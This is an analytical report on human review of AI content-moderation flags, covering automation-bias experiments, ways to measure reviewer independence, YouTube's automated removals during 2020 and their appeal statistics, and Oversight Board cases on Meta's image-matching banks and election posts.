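Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, tested flags at their own company, which generates short video advertisements for online shops. AI models flag possible defects before people review each advertisement scene by scene, and reviewers had to accept or reject every flag. When the flags were visible, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes in 60 advertisements. Two reviewers who later saw the same advertisements without the flags marked 26% on average. One of the two took part in both rounds, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the flags and 19% without them.

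The gap shows that flags change what people report, but it doesn't show which round was closer to the truth. People miss small defects that nobody points out, and they also accept wrong findings. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's product findings, but labels that people had made on other scenes, without seeing any findings, suggested that only 46% were correct. Both figures could be right if the reviewed advertisements had more defects than the labelled scenes, and Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

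The same reviewers rejected 153 of the AI's 187 findings about mispronounced words, so they were not approving everything. This is probably because anyone can check a pronunciation by listening once, while checking a pocket or a logo means comparing video with several photographs. A moderator can likewise confirm in a second that a comment contains a listed slur. It takes much longer to check whether the speaker meant it as a slur, which is the deciding question in a case like the Kenyan comment.

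### Deciding against the clock

Election surges also leave reviewers less time for each post. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) studied time pressure with an invented task in which people followed a page of rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the second of two experiments, half of the 316 participants had an on-screen timer suggesting 60 seconds per patient. Some participants saw the software's recommendation at the start, while others had to give their own answer before seeing it.

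| Type of help | Seconds per case, without timers → with timers | Accuracy, without → with | Weak or wrong advice accepted, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Software's answer first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Person's answer first | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

Hurried people accepted much more of the software's bad advice when they saw its answer from the start. When they had to answer first, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Yet the software helped hurried people most, because their accuracy without it fell sharply. People working with the software still did slightly better than the software alone, which would have scored 0.70.

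In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed shifts. After one timed shift, they kept working fast without the timers. Moderators might likewise keep their election-week habits in the weeks after the vote, when appeals arrive.

Experts are less easily swayed, but they still make errors because of the software. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with software. The software improved their estimates overall, but it also turned correct first judgments into wrong ones at a rate of 7%. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the pathologists gave the software's estimate more weight. Those with more professional experience relied on it less.

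### Why reviewers go along

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, is only one possible cause of these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The bias can be very strong. In an experiment that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system gave them wrong readings.

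A simpler reason people accept a machine's answer is that rejecting it takes more effort. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check readings, supposedly by AI, of greenhouse-gas tables in company reports. Half had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a reading. That half let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct readings, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A review screen that asks for a written reason only when the moderator overrules a flag also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Asking for a reason in both cases, or in neither, would remove the difference.

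In that experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

Fatigue builds up over a shift. One reviewer saw Agarwaal's advertisements both with and without findings on screen. With findings hidden, the reviewer marked the product wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings on screen, the rates stayed fairly level, at 61%, 50% and 59%. The findings may have kept the reviewer attentive, or the reviewer may have relied on them more as attention faded, but one person's session isn't enough to tell which.

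The share of false flags in the queue also matters. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, observes that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. If so, a better classifier makes each remaining false flag more likely to get past the reviewer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study with a similar result, in which recruiters helped by a better AI system read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Beck and colleagues found no such effect in the short run. Three correct readings at the start did not make people trust the next seven more, though a moderator's queue is hundreds of items long.

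Quality scores could also pressure moderators to agree with the flag. If a platform grades moderators on whether they reach the same decision as colleagues who saw the same flag, a moderator who overrules it risks a bad grade even for a correct decision. None of these experiments tested such a score.

A platform could tell these causes apart by changing one condition at a time. Undercorrection caused by fatigue should rise through a shift and fall after a break. If the cause is that false flags are rare, undercorrection should fall when the platform adds more of them to the queue. If people follow flags even when they are fresh, have plenty of time and can disagree as easily as agree, automation bias is the most likely remaining explanation.

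### How to measure independent review

Platforms could point to a high rate of agreement between reviewers and software as proof that the software is accurate, and critics could point to the same rate as proof of rubber-stamping. It supports neither. If π is the precision of the flags, the share that reviewers approve is

A = π(1 − O) + (1 − π)U.

Take 10,000 flags of which 95% are correct. One team reads them carefully and another approves a random 93.6%:

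| | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags rejected (O) | 2% | 6.4% |
| False flags approved (U) | 10% | 93.6% |
| Agreement with the software (A) | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Wrongful removals | 50 | 468 |
| 1 − U − O | 0.88 | 0 |

Both teams agree with the same share of flags, but the random team removes nine times as many legitimate posts. If precision fell to 19%, the careful team's agreement rate would drop to about 27% even if it worked exactly as before. If a team still agreed with 90% of flags at that precision, most of the flags it approved would be false.

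Agreement among several reviewers can mislead in the same way. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community conversations by theme, with five people on each quotation. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With those labels on screen, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. All five people chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the screen had already highlighted them. GPT-4's score against the people's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, although the model had not changed. A platform that tests its classifier against decisions by reviewers who saw the classifier's flags will overrate it.

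A platform can measure U directly by putting false flags on posts it has already confirmed are legitimate and counting how many of those posts its reviewers approve. If U is around 30%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 320 planted flags. Two hundred reviewers could cover that in a day with two each. One reviewer who judges 400 posts a day, 5% of them planted, would need 16 days, so individual scores would come too late for a campaign's last week.

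The planted posts must be as hard to judge as the real ones. Participants in Beck's experiment caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules to recognise. A test made of obvious mistakes would make reviewers look far more independent than they are when they judge satire.

In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of the same posts without seeing the flag. The platform has to mix in unflagged posts, since a moderator who receives only flagged posts knows that each one was flagged. It also needs to know how much blind reviewers differ. The two people who saw Agarwaal's advertisements without being shown findings marked about 33% and 19% of scenes, so part of any gap between a first and a second review is ordinary disagreement. That part may be large for political posts, because people often disagree about what a rule means. Having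 each person decide before the flag appears, as the pathologists did, avoids comparing different people. But it takes longer, and the reviewer must not be able to tell that the post came from a queue of flagged posts.

Override rates, the shares of flags that reviewers reject, are easy to collect and most useful when broken down by category. A single average over Agarwaal's reviewers would not have shown that they rejected most pronunciation findings and accepted most product findings. An override rate near zero is a warning sign in a category known to produce many false flags.

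Time per item is the weakest of these signals. In Beck's experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the readings they judged correctly and on those they got wrong, although people who took longer over the whole task caught somewhat more errors. Schroeder's annotators took longer with suggestions than without, but still adopted them. Very short times are still informative, because nobody can read a thread in two seconds.

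### When software helps reviewers

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online crowdworkers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. The four that did not find it all tested experts on work that fitted their jobs. Where studies did find the bias among such experts, it was much weaker. The result for the Snapchat moderators fits this pattern.

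People also overrule machines that are right. One of the readings in Beck's experiment was correct, but recognising that took some specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. When a moderator rejects a correct flag on a threat, the threat stays online. Machine advice can also correct human biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and merchants. People tended to favour the more powerful side. Suggestions labelled as AI reduced four of these biases and removed another, but they also introduced one and strengthened one.

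The broadest comparison is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

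In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at telling real hotel reviews from fake ones. People identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They classified only 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

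Their later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Results vary widely around both averages, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in its experiments from 2022 and 2023.

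These results suggest that human review of political posts adds most where people understand the language and context better than the software does and have time to use that understanding. In the alien experiment, timers reduced people's unaided accuracy from close to the software's level to well below it. An election surge could do the same to a moderator who normally judges better than the software.

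A platform can also have people decide, before a surge begins, where to trust the classifier. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had 240 crowdworkers write keyword rules for this purpose. The software acts only on comments that contain one of the keywords and that it predicts to be toxic. "You" was a useful keyword because the classifier was good at telling an insult from an ordinary use of the word. The rules made the classifier more precise, both on Wikipedia comments like those in its training data and on unfamiliar Reddit comments. On Reddit, though, the combination did no better than rules that people wrote without any classifier. New campaign slogans are unfamiliar too, so rules that staff write in the spring may help less with posts in the last week of the campaign.

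### Does review become nominal?

Naito argues more generally that once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, review becomes a formality that no longer catches errors. Real review requires V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the time reviewers have. In the worked example's election week, V × L is about three times C.

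Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. The measured support for it comes from patent offices, where examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and weaker ones. This shows that review gets worse as time runs short, but not that there is a point at which it stops working.

The argument also applies only where an institution insists on a human decision for every item. A platform that sends its reviewers only as many flags as they can read keeps those reviews genuine, but has to handle the rest in some other way. The overload must also be persistent, and a campaign surge ends. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up for only 2.6 years, but a platform that doubled its reviewers for the last month of a campaign would need them to keep up only for that month.

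The timed experiment suggests that people reject less bad advice when they have less time, but still reject much of it. When the time per case fell from 76 to 41 seconds, the share of bad advice they accepted rose from 41% to 59%.

As a rough illustration, suppose these rates held for the worked example, with its 199,400 false flags a day in election week. Reviewers who hurried through every flag would wrongly remove about 118,000 posts a day. If they instead reviewed 80,000 flags carefully and software deleted the rest, wrongful removals would total about 161,000. Hurried review would wrongly remove fewer posts unless the hurried reviewers approved more than about 81% of false flags, or 68% if the careful reviewers made no mistakes. The experiment's task, which involved aliens, was very different from judging political speech, and its 41 seconds is nearly twice the 23 that election-week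 reviewers would have. On the other hand, four in five flags would be false, compared with two in five recommendations in the experiment, and people who keep seeing a machine make mistakes may trust it less.

A platform would have trouble seeing the decline in its own records, which include a false flag only when a reviewer rejects it. In this illustration, careful reviewers who could read every flag would reject about 118,000 false ones a day, and hurried reviewers about 82,000. The software's recorded mistakes would then fall by about 30%, even though it had made just as many.

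## YouTube in 2020: removals with most reviewers sent home

In spring 2020 YouTube, Google's video platform, faced the worked example's choice in practice. As the first COVID-19 lockdowns began in March, YouTube announced that it was reducing staff at some sites and that its automated systems would start removing some videos without human review. It sent home many of the about 10,000 people who had been checking its content. Their absence had nothing to do with YouTube's rules or software, so the episode is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one part of a system and allows a before-and-after comparison. It predates today's language models, so it is a test of older classifiers.

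### The choice

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company considered. It could scale back the software and enforce only as much as the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more rule-breaking videos online. Or it could let the software remove more videos, knowing that many would get no human review and that some legitimate ones would be taken down. YouTube chose the second option because, it said, protecting its community came first. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where it expected to remove some legitimate videos, including dares and challenges posted innocently.

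YouTube also tried to reduce the harm from each wrongful removal. It normally warns a channel for its first violation, issues strikes for later ones, and terminates the channel after three strikes within 90 days. During the pandemic, it did not issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke a rule. Speakers whose videos were wrongly removed were therefore less likely to lose their channels. This lowered c_FP, the cost of a wrongful removal in the decision rule, and a lower c_FP justifies a lower threshold.

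The other safeguard was appeal. In its March announcement, quoted at length in Techdirt's *YouTube Warns That, Thanks To Covid-19, It's Handing Over More Content Moderation*, YouTube warned that appeals would take longer. By August it said it had put extra staff on them. Human review thus came after removal instead of before it, and only for videos whose owners appealed.

Lower accuracy on extremism matters for political speech. Meta removed the Ethiopian party's press release under its equivalent rule, and news footage of armed groups can look much like their propaganda.

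### The figures

Google publishes quarterly counts of YouTube video removals, appeals and reinstatements. The figures for the last quarter before the pandemic come from Tubefilter (2020), a trade news site, and Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). For the next two quarters, the exact appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline and the reinstatement counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

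| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 108,779 | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,471 | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Overturn rate | 22% | 25% | 49% |
| Share of all removals reinstated | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The 2019 column is the least comparable because in June 2020 Google stopped counting appeals against penalties other than removal, such as age restrictions, and corrected that quarter's reinstatement figures.

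The widely reported figure of about 11 million removals is right. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives the exact total as 11,401,696. That is 1.87 times the previous quarter's total, slightly less than the "more than double" YouTube described. The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference, since the total was only 27% higher than the 8,988,500 videos removed in the same quarter of 2019. The last quarter of 2019 had the fewest removals since reporting began.

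In late 2019, software was already flagging 90% of the videos YouTube removed (5.3 million of 5.9 million). In the second quarter of 2020, the share was 95% (10.8 million of 11.4 million), according to O'Donovan (2020), a Google UK executive who was answering Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life. The larger change was in who decided whether to remove a video. Google's figures don't show how many removals were fully automatic, because they record who flagged a video first, not whether a person looked at it before YouTube removed it.

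Removals for violent extremism rose about 3.5-fold, from about 260,000 to 921,000, while removals under the child safety and nudity rules roughly doubled. But extremism, where YouTube had deliberately accepted more mistakes, accounted for only about an eighth of the 5.3 million additional removals.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The table does not show what share of YouTube's second-quarter removals were mistakes, because nobody appealed 97% of them. Concluding that half were mistakes assumes that unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, while concluding that the 97% were correct assumes that everyone whose video was wrongly removed appealed.

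Let w be the share of removals that were wrongful, and let r be how many times likelier the owner of a wrongly removed video is to appeal than the owner of a rightly removed one. If the staff who hear appeals always decide correctly, the overturn rate V satisfies

V / (1 − V) = r · w / (1 − w).

The overturn rate equals the share of wrongful removals only if r = 1, meaning that both kinds of owner are equally likely to appeal. Google does not publish r and could not easily observe it. The results for three assumed values are very different:

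| r | Wrongful share, Jan–Mar | Wrongful share, Apr–Jun | Wrongful removals, Jan–Mar | Wrongful removals, Apr–Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 49% | 1.5 million | 5.6 million |
| 5 | 6% | 16% | 380,000 | 1.9 million |
| 20 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 98,000 | 530,000 |

Without any assumption about r, the appeals for April to June are consistent with anywhere from 1.4% to 98.6% of removals being wrongful. The share would be 1.4% if every owner whose video was wrongly removed appealed, and 98.6% if every removal that went unappealed was wrongful.

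The true r is probably well above 1, because people with a good case have more reason to complain. But some owners of rightly removed videos also appeal, since it takes little effort, and many owners of wrongly removed videos don't. Someone who filmed a local rally for forty viewers may have less reason to appeal than a creator who earns a living from YouTube, and may never have appealed anything before. Spammers with disposable accounts can upload again instead of appealing. In late 2019, 52% of removals were for spam or misleading content, so a low overall appeal rate may partly reflect how many spammers there were.

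YouTube says its reviewers normally clear millions of software-flagged videos each quarter, which offers a rough check on the table. If that means at least two million, deleting every flagged video unseen would have caused at least two million wrongful removals in a quarter, close to the table's middle row. The true number could be lower, because YouTube presumably did not delete every flagged video, or higher, because the software was flagging more videos than usual.

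The change in wrongful removals between the quarters is easier to estimate than their level. If r stayed the same, the odds that a removal was wrongful tripled, whatever r was, and the number of wrongful removals rose between 3.7 and 5.4 times across the three rows. But r may have changed. Withholding strikes took away one of a legitimate channel's main reasons to appeal, which would make the real increase larger than this estimate. YouTube's public warnings about mistakes may have encouraged legitimate owners to appeal, which would make it smaller. The share of removals appealed rose only from 2.7% to 2.9% while the overturn rate doubled, so a platform that tracked only appeals per removal would have seen little change.

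The role of appeals also differed between the two quarters. According to the appeals page of Google's *Transparency Report*, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision hears each appeal. That reviewer usually gives a second human opinion in an ordinary quarter, but gave the first one on videos that software had removed alone. Part of the jump from 25% to 49% therefore comes from mistakes that reviewers would previously have caught before a video was removed. Senior reviewers can also be wrong, and automation bias could make them too ready to uphold a removal that they know has already happened.

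The quarterly counts are inexact. Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals and reinstatements are for removals from the previous quarter. Google's log of corrections, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, also lists a quarter in 2023 for which bugs had inflated the reported number of reinstatements from 26,483 to 31,183.

YouTube could measure wrongful removals without relying on appeals by having people judge a random sample of removed videos. If the share of wrongful removals were near 10%, a sample of about 3,500 would estimate it to within one percentage point. That is a small job for a company with thousands of reviewers, although they would still disagree about political speech.

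### What viewers saw

YouTube already takes a random sample to measure the opposite error, leaving up videos that break its rules. Reviewers judge the videos behind a sample of views, and YouTube uses their decisions to estimate its violative view rate, the share of all views that went to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam. In the last quarter of 2020 the rate was 0.16–0.18%, according to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* reports that the rate had been steady for six quarters, a period that includes the surge in removals.

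YouTube almost doubled its removals, and the share of views going to rule-breaking videos stayed about the same. The extra removals may have made up for the missing reviewers and kept that share from rising, or they may have made little difference to what people watched. Of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter, 42% had never been viewed and more than 75% had fewer than ten views, so deleting them could barely change a measure based on views. Owners of the legitimate videos among them lost few existing viewers, but they also lost any audience the videos might have found later.

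The steady rate partly supports YouTube's claim that removing videos more broadly protected viewers, but it isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. That would require comparing YouTube with a version of itself that had lost its reviewers but kept the same thresholds.

### Other things that changed at the same time

YouTube lowered its threshold for removal in the same weeks that it lost reviewers, so the figures combine the effects of both changes. Lockdown also gave people more time to upload videos, and the pandemic brought medical claims for which the classifiers had few examples. The classifiers had fewer human decisions to learn from in those months, and YouTube says it needs human review both to train its systems and to correct them. Removals had also fallen from 9.0 million to 5.9 million between the second and fourth quarters of 2019, while reviewers were still at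 their desks, so some of the later rise might have happened anyway.

The figures do not isolate political speech either. Google sorts removals by the rule a video supposedly broke, and a campaign video could fall under hate speech, harassment, extremism or several other headings. Until the second quarter of 2022, Google counted videos that interfered with democratic processes under "spam, misleading and scams", together with ordinary fraud. The second quarter of 2020 included the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, but the published totals don't include how many protest videos the software removed, or how many of those YouTube restored. The quarter ended four months before the US vote, so it included no election-week surge.

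### Bringing reviewers back

On 20 September 2020, six weeks before that vote, the *Financial Times* reported that YouTube was returning to more human review. The article, which Nieman Lab (2020) excerpted, described the machines as overzealous and said that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules. According to Tubefilter, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the newspaper the reason was that machines couldn't be as precise as people. In the longer extract that Low (2020) reposted, he added that people make more nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

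The approaching election may have influenced the timing, but the reason Mohan gave applies all year, and especially during a campaign, because arguments about candidates often raise questions of hate speech and harassment. In October YouTube extended its rules on both to cover conspiracy theories used to justify violence, such as QAnon, which held that a secret ring of child abusers ran American politics. A new rule is hard for software to apply at first because there are few labelled examples.

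### YouTube since 2020

By the second quarter of 2022, removals had fallen to 4.4 million and the violative view rate to 0.09–0.11%, according to Veitch (2021), *Responses to Questions for the Record*, written answers that YouTube gave US senators after a 2021 hearing and that include later data. Removals then rose past the pandemic peak. In the third quarter of 2025, YouTube removed about 12.14 million videos, of which software had flagged 11.89 million, or 98%, according to The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*. Child safety was the most common reason. YouTube still says it combines automated systems with human review, and the totals don't show how many removals a person checked, so they are not evidence that it has gone back to the emergency arrangement of 2020.

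In March 2025 Google's appeals page listed 9,456,987 removals in a quarter, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. Owners appealed against 5.1% of removals, up from 2.9% in the spring of 2020. They won 15% of those appeals, down from 25% in early 2020, before the software took over. But YouTube reinstated 0.76% of everything it removed, slightly more than the 0.67% of early 2020. More owners of rightly removed videos may have been appealing, which would lower the success rate even if YouTube made just as many mistakes.

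Google's reporting has become somewhat more useful for studying political speech. Since 2022 it has counted removed videos under a separate misinformation heading, which includes interference with democratic processes. The heading also covers medical claims and manipulated footage, so a reader still can't tell how many videos about an election YouTube removed, or how many it later put back.

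## One wrong decision copied many times: the Colombian police cartoon and other Oversight Board cases

The Oversight Board's decisions give the kind of detail about individual mistakes that YouTube's totals for millions of removals lack. In each case the Board questions Meta about a single post and publishes much of what it learns. The Board chooses its cases, so they can't show how often mistakes happen, but they are better evidence of how a mistake starts and why nobody corrects it.

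### How a matching bank works

Large platforms receive many copies of the same pictures. A matching bank, a store of items that people have already judged, saves reviewers from judging every copy. Software converts each image in the bank into a hash, a string of data computed from the picture, and looks for other images with a matching hash. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), each of Meta's banks belongs to a policy or to one section of a policy, and Meta decides whether the software deletes a match, covers it with a warning screen or leaves it alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search posts already on the platform.

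Meta fills some banks ahead of high-risk events such as elections, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. It also keeps "ignore" banks of legitimate images so that copies of them are protected from removal. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022), a US digital-rights group, noted that Meta participates in a database of hashes that technology companies share to find terrorist content, but could not tell whether Meta's own banks include those hashes. If companies share a wrong entry, the mistake can spread to several platforms.

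The software only has to recognise that two pictures are the same, which is much easier than judging what they mean. But it compares the pictures without the words around them, so one person's judgment of a picture applies equally whether it appears in a protester's comment, a news report or a joke.

### The cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, but showed three officers with batons kicking and beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" (baton and kick). In January 2022, Meta's software deleted the comment because a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to an image bank for criminal organisations. The comment had three views and no reports, so Meta would probably never have looked at it without the bank.

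The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but cited its rule on violence and incitement instead of its rule on dangerous organisations. It later accepted that the cartoon broke neither rule, and restored the comment about a month after deleting it, once the Board had selected the case.

The software had removed other copies too. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals (98%). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. After the Board took the case, Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties that came with them.

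The user whose case the Board heard had lost at Meta, so was presumably one of the other five. The 210 users who won their appeals had their posts back and no reason to go to the Board. If Meta had also decided this appeal correctly, the Board might never have heard of the cartoon.

Meta had safeguards against such mistakes. Two reviewers must agree before an image goes into this type of bank. Another system alerts staff when users win many appeals over the same item, and it alerted Meta's engineers around the time of the removal. But nobody had rechecked the cartoon by the time the Board raised the case a month later.

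### One error times the number of copies

When a reviewer wrongly removes a single post, the result is one wrongful removal. When the same decision goes into a bank that also searches old posts, the number is

N = n₀ + λT,

where n₀ is the number of copies already on the platform, λ is the number of new copies people post each day, and T is the number of days until somebody takes the entry out. In a campaign, λ is likely to be high for a political cartoon.

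Appeals do not change these quantities. If a share a of the owners appeal and a share s of those win, (1 − as)N posts stay deleted. If owners appealed 2.9% of removals, as YouTube users did in spring 2020, and won as often as those who appealed the cartoon's removal, 97% of the wrongful removals would stand.

Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, which Meta argued did not accurately reflect the quality of the banks. The Board called the number significant even for a company of Meta's size. The 215 appeals would imply about 1,100 removals if one owner in five appealed, or about 7,400 at YouTube's appeal rate.

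The overturn rate is much more informative here than it was for YouTube. People who did not appeal had lost the same picture as people who did, so the successful appeals were evidence about nearly all the removals. Meta could have spotted the error long before the 210th successful appeal. If the image had belonged in the bank, and reviewers wrongly restored such images one time in ten, the chance of users winning the first five appeals would have been one in 100,000, assuming the reviewers decided independently. In its reply to the Board, Meta described an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses a bank entry after a small number of successful appeals until somebody has checked it again. Some teams already used it in 2023, and Meta expected more to adopt it.

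Careful review before an image goes into a bank is also more worthwhile when the decision will apply to many copies. In the earlier example, a wrongful removal costs 4 and a review costs 0.5. Removing a post that is 98% likely to break a rule has an expected cost of only 0.08, so it isn't worth reviewing. If the decision will apply to 1,000 copies, the expected cost is 80, and the review still costs 0.5.

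A second reviewer helps most when that person makes different mistakes from the first. If each would wrongly add a legitimate image to the bank 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will make that mistake on the same image only 0.25% of the time. If the same feature misleads both, such as a drawing of men beating someone, the rate could be close to 5%.

The Board asked Meta to limit how long a disputed entry can stay in a bank and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta said that some established banks already pull out heavily appealed items within 48 hours for possible review, but it would not set a single limit for all banks. It declined to publish the error rates because later steps may correct earlier mistakes, so figures for the banks alone would be misleading. That is a fair objection to treating a bank's error rate as Meta's overall error rate. But the later steps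 had not corrected the cartoon's entry, and a process that corrects only appealed posts would not have helped people who never appealed.

### Two mistakes under one rule

In August 2024, Meta removed a satirical image of Harris and Walz. A user had put the candidates' faces on the poster for the 1994 comedy *Dumb and Dumber*, in which the two characters pinch each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta's bullying rule bans "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". Meta reviewed the image again only after the Oversight Board raised the user's appeal, and then decided that pinching someone through clothing did not count as sexual activity. Meta's *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) attributes the removal to an "initial review", which could mean software or a person. Copying played no known part in the removal. The Board published its decision on 23 October, less than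 two weeks before the vote.

The Board had earlier urged Meta to adopt proper procedures for judging satire. Meta said it had done so, but it had published no evidence of this. It had also declined to add examples to the rule of posts that do and do not break it.

Meta made the opposite mistake under the same rule when it left up an AI-generated nude image of a female public figure. A user reported the image as pornography, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had reviewed it, and also closed the user's appeal automatically, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). After the Board selected the case, Meta deleted the image and put it in a matching bank, which this time multiplied a correct decision.

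### Seven reviewers and one video

People can miss a violation even when several of them check the same post. On 3 January 2023, two days after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president of Brazil, a Facebook user posted a video in which a general who supported the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, urged people to go to Congress and the Supreme Court. The post also included a picture of a fire in the square outside those buildings, with text over it calling on viewers to come to Brasília and storm it.

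According to the Oversight Board's *Brazilian general's speech* (2023), four users reported the video seven times in two days. Seven reviewers, all fluent in Portuguese, found no violation, and none passed the video to a specialist. On 8 January, Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential offices. Meta removed the video on 20 January, after the Board shortlisted the case. By the time the Board ruled, people had played it more than 18,000 times.

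Meta bans calls to force entry to a government building only in places it has temporarily declared high-risk. It had declared the whole of Brazil high-risk in September 2022, so the rule applied, but the special centre it had set up to monitor the election was no longer running in January.

Meta had no record of the reviewers' reasons, so it could only suggest that they might have mistaken the call to action for a neutral comment, been confused by several updates to their instructions, or missed the violation in the video. The Board concluded that the reviewers had probably not watched the video carefully or to the end. It lasts 92 seconds, longer than the 72 seconds that careful reviewers have for each flag in the worked example.

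If each reviewer had a 30% chance of missing such a video, and their errors were independent, all seven would miss about one such video in 4,600. That is bound to happen sometimes on a platform of Facebook's size, and the Board selects striking cases. But the campaign group Ekō told the Board that similar posts stayed up even after the riots, which suggests the reviewers shared a cause of error, such as unclear instructions or too little time. An eighth reviewer working under the same conditions would probably have helped less than giving one of the seven time to watch the whole video.

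### The Board's conclusions in the 2024 election year

In *Content Moderation in a Historic Election Year* (2024), written before the US vote, the Oversight Board drew general conclusions from its election cases. It told companies to provide enough reviewers before, during and after elections, including in countries where the companies earn little, and to make sure those reviewers know the local language and politics. The period after an election matters because the Brazilian video appeared two months after the run-off.

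The Board found that Meta often had difficulty distinguishing figurative political criticism from credible threats. Iranian protesters used the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei", against the country's Supreme Leader. Meta removed a substantial number of posts containing it before the Board ruled that the slogan should be allowed. The mistake spread without an image bank because Meta applied one overly literal reading of a rule to everyone who used the slogan. The Kenyan slur list similarly affected everyone who used the word "tugeges".

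The Board also found that removing individual posts does little against a coordinated campaign to disrupt an election. After the Brazilian case, it had asked Meta to measure how effective its election work was. Meta had only been counting removals, views and clicks on election labels, and it promised to develop measures of success by late 2024. In its Harris–Walz decision that October, the Board noted that Meta had reported progress.

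These conclusions summarise the Board's own cases, so they are not an independent check on those cases. The Board also did not estimate how many reviewers its staffing recommendation would require.

### Cross-check and its lists

Meta also tries to prevent wrongful removals through cross-check, a programme that since 2013 has added human review before Meta acts against certain accounts. The programme became widely known in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked the Board for advice. Meta said it was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily.

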